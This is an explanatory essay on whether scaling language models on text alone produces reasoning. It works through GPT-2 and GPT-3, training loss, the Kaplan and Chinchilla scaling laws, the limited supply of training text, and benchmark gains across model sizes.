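# Does Scaling Language Models on Text Alone Produce Useful Reasoning? The Evidence from GPT-2, GPT-3 and After

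## GPT-2, GPT-3 and the meaning of scaling on text alone

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. It can write by repeatedly choosing a word from those probabilities. The AI company OpenAI published the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and its successor, GPT-3, in May 2020. GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2, but it was about a hundred times larger and OpenAI trained it on far more text. It did better on almost every language task.

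That result started an argument that is still going. GPT-3 improved at translation, arithmetic and answering questions although nobody had trained it for any of them, so a still larger model might reason, meaning that it would work out answers it had not simply memorised. But predicting text well and reasoning might be separate skills. Some of the disagreement comes from people on both sides using "text alone" and "useful" in more than one sense.

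### How a language model predicts text

Radford, Wu and colleagues described GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which range from a single byte to a whole common word. They built a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens by starting with the 256 possible bytes and merging sequences that often occur together. A rare surname splits into several tokens. Because any string can be broken into bytes, the model can assign a probability to any text.

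The network that turns tokens into probabilities is a transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention. For every position in the text, it computes how much each earlier token should count and mixes in that token's numbers accordingly. In "the trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", attention is how information from "trophy" can reach the position of "it". A small feed-forward network then transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into a probability for each possible next token. The adjustable numbers in these calculations, called parameters or weights, start out random, and training changes them.

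The probability of a whole text x, with tokens s₁ to sₙ, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Training a model to predict the next token means adjusting its parameters so that the product of the probabilities it assigns to successive tokens is high for real text. Suppose the model is given "The kettle" and the text continues "began to boil.", with the full stop as its own token. If the model assigns "began" a probability of 0.1, "to" 0.8, "boil" 0.25 and the full stop 0.5, the product is 0.01. Products over long texts become unmanageably small, so researchers take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, a measure of surprise in units called nats. The four values here are 2.30, 0.22, 1.39 and 0.69. Their average, 1.15 nats per token, is the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the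 loss, here about 3.2, so the model's predictions were about as uncertain as an even choice among roughly three tokens. If a better model gave "boil" 0.5 instead of 0.25, the loss would fall to 0.98 and the perplexity to 2.7.

The average loss weights all tokens equally. Failing to predict a digit in a sum adds no more to the loss than failing to predict an equally improbable adjective, though the digit may be the whole point of the sentence. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists this among the limits of its approach.

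Learning to predict text might teach a model more than fluent prose because the text contains examples of other tasks. Radford and colleagues found sentences in their training data that quote a French phrase and then give the English, and a model has to translate to predict the English well. They also argued more generally that ordinary training on a task scores a model only on the answers, while language modelling scores it on the entire text, answers included. A model that predicted everything as well as possible would therefore also give the best possible answers, but Radford and colleagues acknowledged that the difficulty is getting close to such a model. In their preliminary experiments, large language models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

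### What changed between the two models

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2019 | May 2020 |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Layers | 48 | 96 |
| Width (numbers per token) | 1,600 | 12,288 |
| Context window (text it can take in at once) | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Training text | WebText: just over 8 million web documents, 40 GB | A run of 300 billion tokens from filtered Common Crawl, WebText2, two book collections and English Wikipedia |
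| Architecture | Transformer | The same, except that alternate layers limit attention to nearby tokens |

GPT-3's extra parameters all come from having twice as many transformer layers as GPT-2, each nearly eight times as wide. A layer of width d holds about 12d² parameters, a third of them in attention and the rest in the feed-forward network. Multiplying by the number of layers gives 1.47 billion parameters for GPT-2 and 174 billion for GPT-3.

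The training text changed more than the architecture did between GPT-2 and GPT-3. For GPT-2's WebText, Radford and colleagues collected pages linked from Reddit posts that had earned at least three points from other users, which suggested that someone had found the page worth reading. Brown and colleagues needed much more text for GPT-3. They took 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and kept the 570 gigabytes that most resembled text of known quality. They also sampled the better sources more heavily relative to their size. Common Crawl supplied 60% of the training mix, but training went through less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text, compared with 3.4 passes through Wikipedia.

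GPT-3 has more parameters than GPT-2, but it also has a longer context window and was trained on a larger and different set of text, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of size. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, partly to check whether loss falls as smoothly with size as earlier work on scaling laws had predicted. That series is better evidence about the effect of size than the comparison with GPT-2.

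They estimated the computation by counting. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four operations more. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations

A machine performing a quadrillion operations a second would need about ten years to train GPT-3. The estimate leaves out the attention step, which usually adds less than 10%.

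### Testing a model and training it further

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 without changing its weights. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains only an instruction, such as a request to translate a word into French. A one-shot test adds one solved example, and a few-shot test adds several, typically 10 to 100, or as many as fit into the context window. When examples in the prompt improve the answers, researchers call this in-context learning. In fine-tuning, developers change the weights by training the model further on examples of one task, usually thousands or more. Before GPT-3, this was the normal way to get good results.

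The terms "zero-shot" and "few-shot" did not yet have settled meanings in 2019. Radford and colleagues described all of GPT-2's results as zero-shot, although they put example pairs in the prompt for translation and question answering. Those tests were few-shot by the GPT-3 paper's definitions.

Few-shot success also doesn't show whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the examples or recognised one it had met during training, a distinction that matters greatly when judging whether it can reason. Brown and colleagues could not tell which had happened. They thought that unscrambling words and using made-up words were probably new to GPT-3, but that it must have learned translation during training.

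GPT-2 and GPT-3, as first published, were base models, meaning they had only been through pretraining, the long first stage of next-token prediction. Developers now add more stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the stages used for the team's largest model. Pretraining covers 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including reasoning and records of AI agents at work. Post-training is everything after that. The K2 Team begins it with reinforcement learning, in which the model acts in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated customer, a verifier scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The team then fine-tunes the model on demonstrations.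 Other developers order the steps differently. OLMo 2, an open model and one of six compared in *Represented but misread* (2026), was first fine-tuned on examples, then trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, and then trained with reinforcement learning.

According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), "mid-training" has no standard definition, and developers also differ on where a "base model" ends. *GLM-5* (2026), from the GLM-5 Team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, includes mid-training in base-model training, for a total of 28.5 trillion tokens. That is nearly a hundred times as many as GPT-3 was trained on, and much of the text used to train recent base models is of a kind GPT-3 never had. For example, roughly 10 trillion tokens of the K2 Team's pretraining text are synthetic, meaning they were generated by software, mostly other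 language models. Good reasoning in a 2026 base model therefore does not show that GPT-3's recipe would have produced the same ability with more web pages and more parameters.

### Two readings of "text alone"

"Text alone" can describe the data or the training. In the first sense, text-only data, the model is trained on text, without images, sound or physical interaction, but developers may use any training method. In the second, prediction-only training, the model learns only by predicting text, without rewards or human feedback.

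GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained only on text and only by prediction, so in 2020 there was little need to distinguish the two conditions. Brown and colleagues expected pure prediction to run into limits, and they suggested three remedies: learning the objective from humans, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and adding images. The first two add training beyond prediction but can still use only text. Adding images changes the data, though the model can still be trained only by prediction.

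GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in August 2026, shows why it matters to distinguish training on text from training only to predict text. Its data are text. Nathan Lambert pointed out in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that the flagship GLM models have had no visual capabilities, and TechNode reported that a smaller sibling, GLM-5.3-Flash, was the first in the GLM-5 series to take in images and video natively. But GLM-5.3's training goes well beyond prediction. Z.ai states in the model card that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain comes from post-training. The score on Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of long tasks at a computer's command line, rose from 4.6 for GLM-5.2 to 28.3 for GLM-5.3. The score on GDPval-AA v2, the firm Artificial Analysis's rating of models on professional work, rose from 1,508 to 1,769.

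GLM-5.3 is good evidence that text is enough data for a model to do demanding technical work, at least when the work itself happens in text, as programming does. But it also suggests that predicting text is not enough training, since GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share the same base model and their scores on a hard test differed six-fold. Because GLM-5.2 had also been through post-training, the scores measure what more post-training adds, not what the base model could do alone. They also don't show whether the additional training created new abilities or brought out ones that pretraining had already produced, which heavily affects how much credit prediction deserves.

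Both readings have borderline cases. Lambert quotes Z.ai as crediting more training environments, more varied tasks and more computing power. A model in such an environment may still see only text, but an error message that follows a failed command is a response to something the model did, and no archive of web pages contains it. The borderline case for prediction-only training is a model that learns to predict text written by a reward-trained model, since it gets some of the benefit of those rewards without ever receiving one.

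### Three tests of "useful"

The easiest test of a model's usefulness is whether it beats a trivial baseline, a method that involves no understanding. A harder test is whether it can compete with systems trained for the specific task. The hardest test is whether it is worth using in real work, given its mistakes, the time spent checking its output and the cost of running it.

GPT-2 could summarise news articles without being trained for the task, but it did so poorly. Radford and colleagues prompted the model by adding "TL;DR:" after each article, and scored its summaries by how much of their wording matched reference summaries. GPT-2 averaged 21.40, compared with 20.98 for three sentences picked at random from the article and 32.75 for the best system trained for summarisation. Its summaries also confused details such as how many cars had been in a crash. Radford and colleagues wrote that,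 for practical purposes, GPT-2's zero-shot performance in general was "still far from use-able".

A model can do well on one of these tests without reasoning. GPT-2 matched several systems trained for the task in reading comprehension, but Radford and colleagues found signs in its answers of simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document.

Whether a model is worth using also depends on the task. In discussing disinformation, Brown and colleagues noted that a bot that writes coherently 99% of the time still needs a person to catch the remaining 1%, which limits how far such an operation can grow. Legitimate uses also require checking, so a model of modest accuracy may be well worth using where checking is quick, but even a much more accurate one may be worthless if a single missed error would be ruinous.

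Views on this question fall roughly into three camps. Optimists hold that next-token prediction at sufficient scale will produce reasoning, because reasoning helps to predict text. Sceptics hold that scale improves imitation and broadens recall, but that reasoning needs something that predicting text cannot provide. A middle camp holds that large-scale prediction is necessary but not sufficient. In this view, it builds the knowledge and skills that reasoning draws on, but further training is needed to make the model reason dependably.

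Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was "not the path forward", citing small gains on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues replied that GPT-3 scored much higher on the test and that scaling still looked promising. In their section on limitations, however, they judged that pure prediction would probably need to be combined with a different approach.

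## What the training loss shows

Training a language model means lowering its loss, so the loss is the most direct evidence of what scale does. The loss kept falling between GPT-2 and GPT-3, so regularly that researchers can forecast it with a short formula. If it had stopped, optimists about scaling would have had little evidence for their view. It is harder to determine what the falling loss shows about reasoning.

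### Power laws for size, data and compute

Four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported how the loss changes with scale. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of WebText2, an extended version of GPT-2's training set, and measured the loss on pages they had kept out of training. When one ingredient was scarce and the others plentiful, the loss followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in the scarce ingredient multiplied the loss by the same factor:

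L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions, and D is the number of training tokens. C is the computation used in training, assuming the developer divides it optimally between a larger model and longer training. It is measured in petaflop/s-days, each of which is the work of a machine that does a quadrillion operations a second for a day.

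| Ingredient | Exponent | A tenfold increase multiplies the loss by | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 0.84 | about 9,000-fold |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 0.80 | about 1,500-fold |
| Compute | 0.050 | 0.89 | about a million-fold |

The loss falls steadily as models grow, but each further reduction takes a large increase in size. By the first formula, a hundredfold increase, roughly the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, should cut the loss by about 30% if there is enough training text.

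The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. As the loss on web pages fell, the loss on books and Wikipedia fell by about the same amount, although the models had trained only on web pages. The larger models were therefore learning something about written English in general, not just patterns specific to their training data.

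Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theoretical explanation for any of these scaling laws, so they could not say when to trust them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because different experimental conditions can give different slopes.

GPT-3 was a test of the compute law well outside the range of the original experiments. Brown and colleagues plotted loss against compute for their eight models and six much smaller ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. The trend continued over another hundredfold increase in compute, with only small deviations. They also measured perplexity on the Penn Treebank, whose text predates the modern internet and so was unlikely to be in the training data. GPT-3 scored 20.5, against 35.8 for GPT-2, so its advantage did not come merely from having seen the test text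 before.

### The loss floor and GPT-3's shortage of text

The 2020 formulas must fail at some scale, because they give a loss that approaches zero, while even a perfect predictor would be uncertain about some words. After "The kettle began to", for example, the next word could be "boil", "whistle" or "leak". The loss that remains because of this uncertainty is called the irreducible loss, or the entropy of the text. Kaplan and colleagues saw a sign of this limit in their results. Their laws for compute and data contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, where the loss would be about 1.7 nats per token. They conjectured that this loss might be roughly the entropy of language, but the contradiction could occur at a scale ten times larger or smaller.

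Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. For a model of GPT-3's size and training length, 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives

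1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.00 nats per token.

Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

Both figures refer to the text and tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues used, so 2.00 is not the loss that OpenAI measured for GPT-3 on its own data. Too little training text added four times as much to GPT-3's loss as limited size did. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same 300 billion tokens would have reached a loss of only 1.94, about the same as Chinchilla, which has less than half of GPT-3's parameters.

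Chinchilla took nearly twice as much computation as GPT-3, and part of its advantage comes from that. But the computation used for GPT-3 could have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, and the formula gives that model a loss of 1.96. Hoffmann and colleagues made a fairer comparison with Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on 300 billion tokens with the same amount of computation as Chinchilla. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large collection of varied text. Its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 7.16, against 7.75 for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that leakage could explain some of this, since a larger training set is more likely to include the test passages, but Chinchilla also did better on most question-answering and reasoning tasks.

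With ten times as much computing, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments that training makes to the weights. Developers normally reduce it over the course of a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had reduced it on the same schedule for all their models. A run that stops partway through a long schedule has not yet made its final, finer adjustments, so its loss is higher than that of a run planned to end at that point. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites later work on another cause, which is that Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary parameters out of their count. It also confirms that Hoffmann and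 colleagues' advice holds under a range of changes to the analysis.

The constants have proved less reliable than the advice. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published graph and refitted the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants did not fit these points. One reason was that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run. The other was that the fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. The program had also produced margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

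Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E at 1.82, A at 482, B at 2,085, α at 0.348 and β at 0.366. These values give GPT-3 a loss of 2.01 and Chinchilla a loss of 1.97. GPT-3's data penalty falls to 0.13 but is still more than twice its size penalty. Chinchilla was 0.25 nats above the old floor and is 0.16 above the new one, so a modest change in the fit removed more than a third of the apparent room for improvement. Nobody has measured the floor directly. Both estimates of it come from extending a fitted curve to infinite size and infinite data.

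### What a smooth curve establishes

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates two claims that are often both called the scaling hypothesis. The weak version is that test loss falls as a power law in training compute. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the weak version falsifiable but uninteresting, because people care about loss only if it is connected to ability. They think the strong version is important, but that it can't be falsified as its supporters state it, because nobody specifies in advance which ability will appear and when.

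The weak hypothesis matters because the optimists need it to be true. If the loss had flattened at GPT-3's scale, there would have been little reason to expect reasoning from a larger run of the same kind. The strong version could also become testable if researchers learned to forecast scores on particular tasks, as *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports doing for models of up to 17 billion parameters.

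But the weak version does not imply the strong one, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a chain of reasoning, such as the result at the end of a calculation. If a model raises its probability for those tokens from 0.1 to 0.9, it goes from usually failing to usually succeeding, but its average loss falls by only ln 9 / 1,000, or about 0.002 nats. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that two runs differing only in their random starting point vary by about 0.02 nats, ten times as much. A large improvement in reasoning could therefore have too small an effect on the loss to detect. A model could also lower its loss by much more than 0.002 nats by getting better at names, spelling and style, without reasoning any better.

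Kaplan and colleagues made a similar point in 2020. They compared the loss to the growth of an economy, which can be smooth while particular technologies come and go, and wrote that steady improvement might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability". The comparison doesn't show whether the smooth curve hides any particular change. Nor is the curve evidence for the usual argument that it must, which is the theoretical one that only reasoning can produce the last small reductions in loss.

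Ability can also rise while the pretraining loss stays the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. They had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. This is a problem for anyone who treats loss as a complete measure of progress, but less so for the middle camp, who never expected prediction to be enough.

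### The limited stock of human text

Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with a trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens and one with 10 trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. Whether that much usable text exists soon became a practical question.

In 2022 the research group Epoch AI estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to be using all of it by 2024. Its revised estimate, in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), is 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The group raised its estimate because of findings that carefully filtered web pages are better training material than hand-picked collections, and that models can train on the same text several times without much harm. The new calculation starts from about 510 trillion tokens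 on the indexed web. It assumes that 10% to 40% of this is good enough to use once duplicates are removed, and that repetition can increase the usable amount by a factor of up to five.

If trends continue, they expect developers to be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. The date depends on how developers choose model size. Many now train a smaller model on far more text than the recommended Chinchilla amount, because a small model is cheaper to run. At five times the recommended amount, the stock would last until 2027, and at a hundred times it would have run out in 2025. The 28.5 trillion tokens used to train GLM-5's base model are about a tenth of the estimated stock.

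Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that training on the full stock of 300 trillion tokens of text would shrink the data penalty from GPT-3's 0.25 nats to 0.04, or to 0.01 with the corrected constants. These figures are rough, because the stock is 600 times larger than the largest dataset used to fit the formula. If they are approximately right, the stock contains enough text to bring the average loss close to its floor, and any reasoning that a model has yet to learn from text accounts for a few hundredths of a nat.

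Recent work has concentrated on getting more out of the same text. The older laws do not distinguish fresh tokens from repeated ones, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a correction from earlier work in which the value of each repetition decays exponentially. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of repetitions after the first pass, the effective amount of data is

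U × [1 + k(1 − e^(−R/k))]

where k is a constant that researchers fit to experiments. If k were 10, four passes over a text would be worth about 3.6 times its length in fresh text, and no number of passes would be worth more than 11 times. The first few repetitions are nearly free and later ones add almost nothing.

Too many passes can also cause overfitting, in which the model starts to memorise its training text and its loss on new text rises. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that earlier laws for repeated data did not account for this effect. Stronger regularisation, a group of techniques that discourage memorising, corrected it. With the right amount for each model size, the loss again fell as a power law. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered it further. Even with unlimited computation, the standard method would have needed about five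 times as much data to match the best combination of regularisation and averaging, though the experiments used only 200 million tokens, 1,500 times fewer than GPT-3's training run.

Developers can also stretch the supply of human text with synthetic text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a single law for runs that use extra computation to train on tokens derived from a fixed body of text, whether by repeating it, paraphrasing it or having one model learn from another's output. The law distinguishes runs limited by computation, by data and by model size. It counts each derived token as a fraction of a fresh one, and the fraction depends on the method. Derived text can therefore postpone the shortage, but developers cannot predict the loss by adding it to the count of human text in the Chinchilla formula.

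### Pretraining runs in 2025 and 2026

For several years the leading laboratories published almost nothing about their training losses. Outsiders had to guess whether more pretraining was still worthwhile, and the laboratories' behaviour suggested that it was a worse investment than the alternatives. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that training models to reason offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost of a larger pretraining run. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that pretraining "isn't dead" and was only on hold until the returns from reasoning fell to the same level. On this account, the pause in scaling up pretraining was a decision about cost, not a sign that the scaling laws had failed.

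In November 2026 OpenAI released the losses of 13 base models it had trained since GPT-3.5, including GPT-4.5 and, most recently, GPT-6.2 Astra. All were measured on the same held-out portion of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year over the following nine months, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the losses as confirmation that pretraining has not levelled off.

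In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had co-led the 2020 work on scaling laws, published the company's own curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds.

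The flattening that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin said would refute the weak hypothesis has not happened, at least at these two companies. But both curves plot loss against time, and the hypothesis concerns loss against computation. If loss follows a power law with a floor, a company that kept the same methods and kind of data and increased its computation by a constant factor each year would see smaller improvements each year. OpenAI's improvement instead grew sevenfold. Either its use of computation jumped or its methods and data improved, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without knowing the computation behind each model. OpenAI also measured the loss only on code, so a larger share of code in the training data could lower it without an equal improvement on other text.

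*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from Magic, a smaller company, fits a scaling law to held-out losses from the company's own training runs, which ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ operations and so span GPT-3's 3 × 10²³. With about half of GPT-3's computation, Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, which had taken some 50 times as much. It then scaled up tenfold and outperformed every open base model on tests of perplexity. A power law still describes how loss falls as a developer scales up one training recipe, but a better recipe can lower the loss at every scale by more than a tenfold increase in computation would.

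Much of the improvement in training recipes seems to have come from better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined typical model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with typical public datasets from the same years. For a fixed amount of computation, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. They had to compare the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses are not comparable between models trained on different text. Their largest runs used about 30,000 times less computation than GPT-3. If the same split holds at full scale, a good part of the improvement since 2020 that looks like the effect of scale came from choosing better training text.

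## Benchmark gains from GPT-2 to GPT-3

Benchmarks measure what a model can do more directly than the loss does. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, so researchers can use it to compare models. GPT-3 beat GPT-2 on every benchmark for which both papers give a score. The gains came from a larger model, different training text and better prompts, and only some of them were on tasks that need much reasoning.

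### Scores that both papers report

| Task | What the model has to do | Measure | GPT-2 | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | Predict text that predates the web | Perplexity (lower is better) | 35.8 | 20.5 | – |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | % correct | 63.2 | 76.2 | 86.4 |
| Winograd schemas | Work out what a pronoun refers to | % correct | 70.7 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
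| CoQA | Answer a series of questions about a passage | F1 | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| Natural Questions | Answer factual questions from memory | % correct | 4.1* | 14.6 | 29.9 |
| French to English | Translate | BLEU | 11.5* | 21.2 | 39.2 |
| English to French | Translate | BLEU | 5* | 25.2 | 32.6 |

*The prompts for these GPT-2 scores contained example pairs.

F1 measures how closely the words in an answer match those in a reference answer, and extra or missing words lower the score. BLEU measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference translation. Both run from 0 to 100.

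On some of these benchmarks, the model went from barely working to competitive. GPT-2's translations into French were slightly worse than replacing each word with its equivalent from a bilingual word list. GPT-3's few-shot translations from French into English scored above 35.0, the best supervised result Brown and colleagues could find, although they doubted that it was the true record. On CoQA, where people score about 89, the model's gap to human performance shrank from 34 points to 4. Natural Questions remained hard for GPT-3. Its score of 29.9% was seven times GPT-2's, but T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, reached 36.6% after fine-tuning, also without looking anything up.

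The tasks differ in how much reasoning they require. Natural Questions mainly tests how many facts a model has stored, while Winograd schemas come closer to testing reasoning. In a typical schema, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase "because it was too big", and the model has to identify what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, and grammar gives no clue. The model picks whichever of the two readings it assigns the higher probability. Guessing would get half of the schemas right, whereas GPT-2 got about 70% right and GPT-3 about 90%.

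### What changed besides size

GPT-3's training text suited some of these tests much better than GPT-2's did. Radford and colleagues had removed all Wikipedia pages from GPT-2's training set because many benchmarks draw on Wikipedia. GPT-3's training text included Wikipedia, which contains the kind of detail that Natural Questions tests. Radford and colleagues had also filtered out non-English pages, which left only about 10 megabytes of French. In GPT-3's training set, 7% of the words were in languages other than English. Training on far more French should improve a model's French translation even if the model is no larger.

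The evaluation methods also changed. On LAMBADA, GPT-2 often gave a word that could continue the sentence but not end it, so Radford and colleagues filtered out such words, raising the score from 52.7% to 63.2%. Brown and colleagues instead showed GPT-3 several fill-in-the-blank examples, from which it could infer that the answer was a single final word. The method of generating answers also differed. GPT-2 took the most probable token at each step, while GPT-3 answered free-form questions using beam search, which kept four partial answers and chose among them at the end.

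The number of examples in the prompt matters most for translation and factual questions. GPT-2's prompts for these tasks already included example pairs, so GPT-3's zero-shot scores are the wrong ones to compare with GPT-2's. GPT-3's few-shot scores are a closer comparison, but GPT-3 was given 64 examples and had a context window twice as long as GPT-2's.

Brown and colleagues also trained a smaller GPT-3 model on the same text as the full one. It has 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2's 1.5 billion, so any lead it has over GPT-2 must come from something other than size. Comparing the two makes it possible to estimate how much those other differences mattered.

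| Task | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Small GPT-3, 1.3 billion | Full GPT-3, 175 billion | Share of the gain without added size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, zero-shot | 52.7 | 63.6 | 76.2 | 46% |
| CoQA, zero-shot | 55 | 65.3 | 81.5 | 39% |
| Winograd, zero-shot | 70.7 | 76.9 | 88.3 | 35% |
| Natural Questions, with examples | 4.1 | 9.7 | 29.9 | 22% |

The LAMBADA row uses GPT-2's score without the filter, because Brown and colleagues mention the filter only as an earlier workaround. With the filter, GPT-2 would match the small GPT-3. On these four tasks, between a fifth and a half of the apparent gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did not come from using a larger model. On CoQA, even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters scored 55.0, the same as a GPT-2 model more than four times its size.

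Training time probably accounts for part of the difference, since Radford and colleagues noted that GPT-2's predictions on unseen text were still improving with more training. For translation, the new training text seems to have mattered more. The 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model reached 20.7 BLEU from Romanian into English with 64 examples, nearly double GPT-2's score from French. The languages differ, so the comparison is rough, but added size can't explain the lead because this model is smaller than GPT-2.

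### Eight sizes of the same model

Comparing the eight GPT-3 models with each other avoids these complications, because they all trained on the same mixture of text and Brown and colleagues tested them on the same benchmarks in the same formats. The table gives the zero-shot score, then the few-shot score, for four of the sizes.

| Task | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
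| LAMBADA | 42.7 / 22.0 | 63.6 / 57.0 | 72.5 / 81.3 | 76.2 / 86.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.2 / 7.0 | 19.7 / 32.1 | 41.8 / 57.5 | 64.3 / 71.2 |
| WebQuestions | 1.8 / 5.5 | 4.6 / 19.6 | 8.2 / 33.5 | 14.4 / 41.5 |
| HellaSwag | 33.7 / 33.5 | 54.7 / 54.9 | 70.9 / 71.3 | 78.9 / 79.3 |
| Winogrande | 52.0 / 51.3 | 58.7 / 59.1 | 67.9 / 70.0 | 70.2 / 77.7 |
| SuperGLUE average | 40.6 / 50.2 | 49.6 / 60.0 | 54.4 / 66.9 | 58.2 / 73.2 |

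TriviaQA and WebQuestions test factual knowledge, HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the best ending to a story or a set of instructions, and Winogrande is a harder collection of Winograd-style sentences. SuperGLUE combines eight tests of language understanding. Scores in every row rise with model size, so the larger models' lower loss came with better performance on tasks nobody had trained them for. Brown and colleagues found the same on most of the benchmarks they tried.

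Brown and colleagues also found that few-shot scores often rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores. On WebQuestions, adding examples to the prompt raised the smallest model's score by 4 points and the largest model's by 27. On LAMBADA, examples lowered the smallest model's score by 21 points and raised the largest model's by 10. They suggested that larger models may be better at learning from the prompt.

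This pattern does not hold on every benchmark. On HellaSwag, examples in the prompt made almost no difference at any model size. On TriviaQA, they raised the score of the 13-billion-parameter model by 16 points but that of the full GPT-3 by only 7, because the zero-shot score rose faster with size than the few-shot score.

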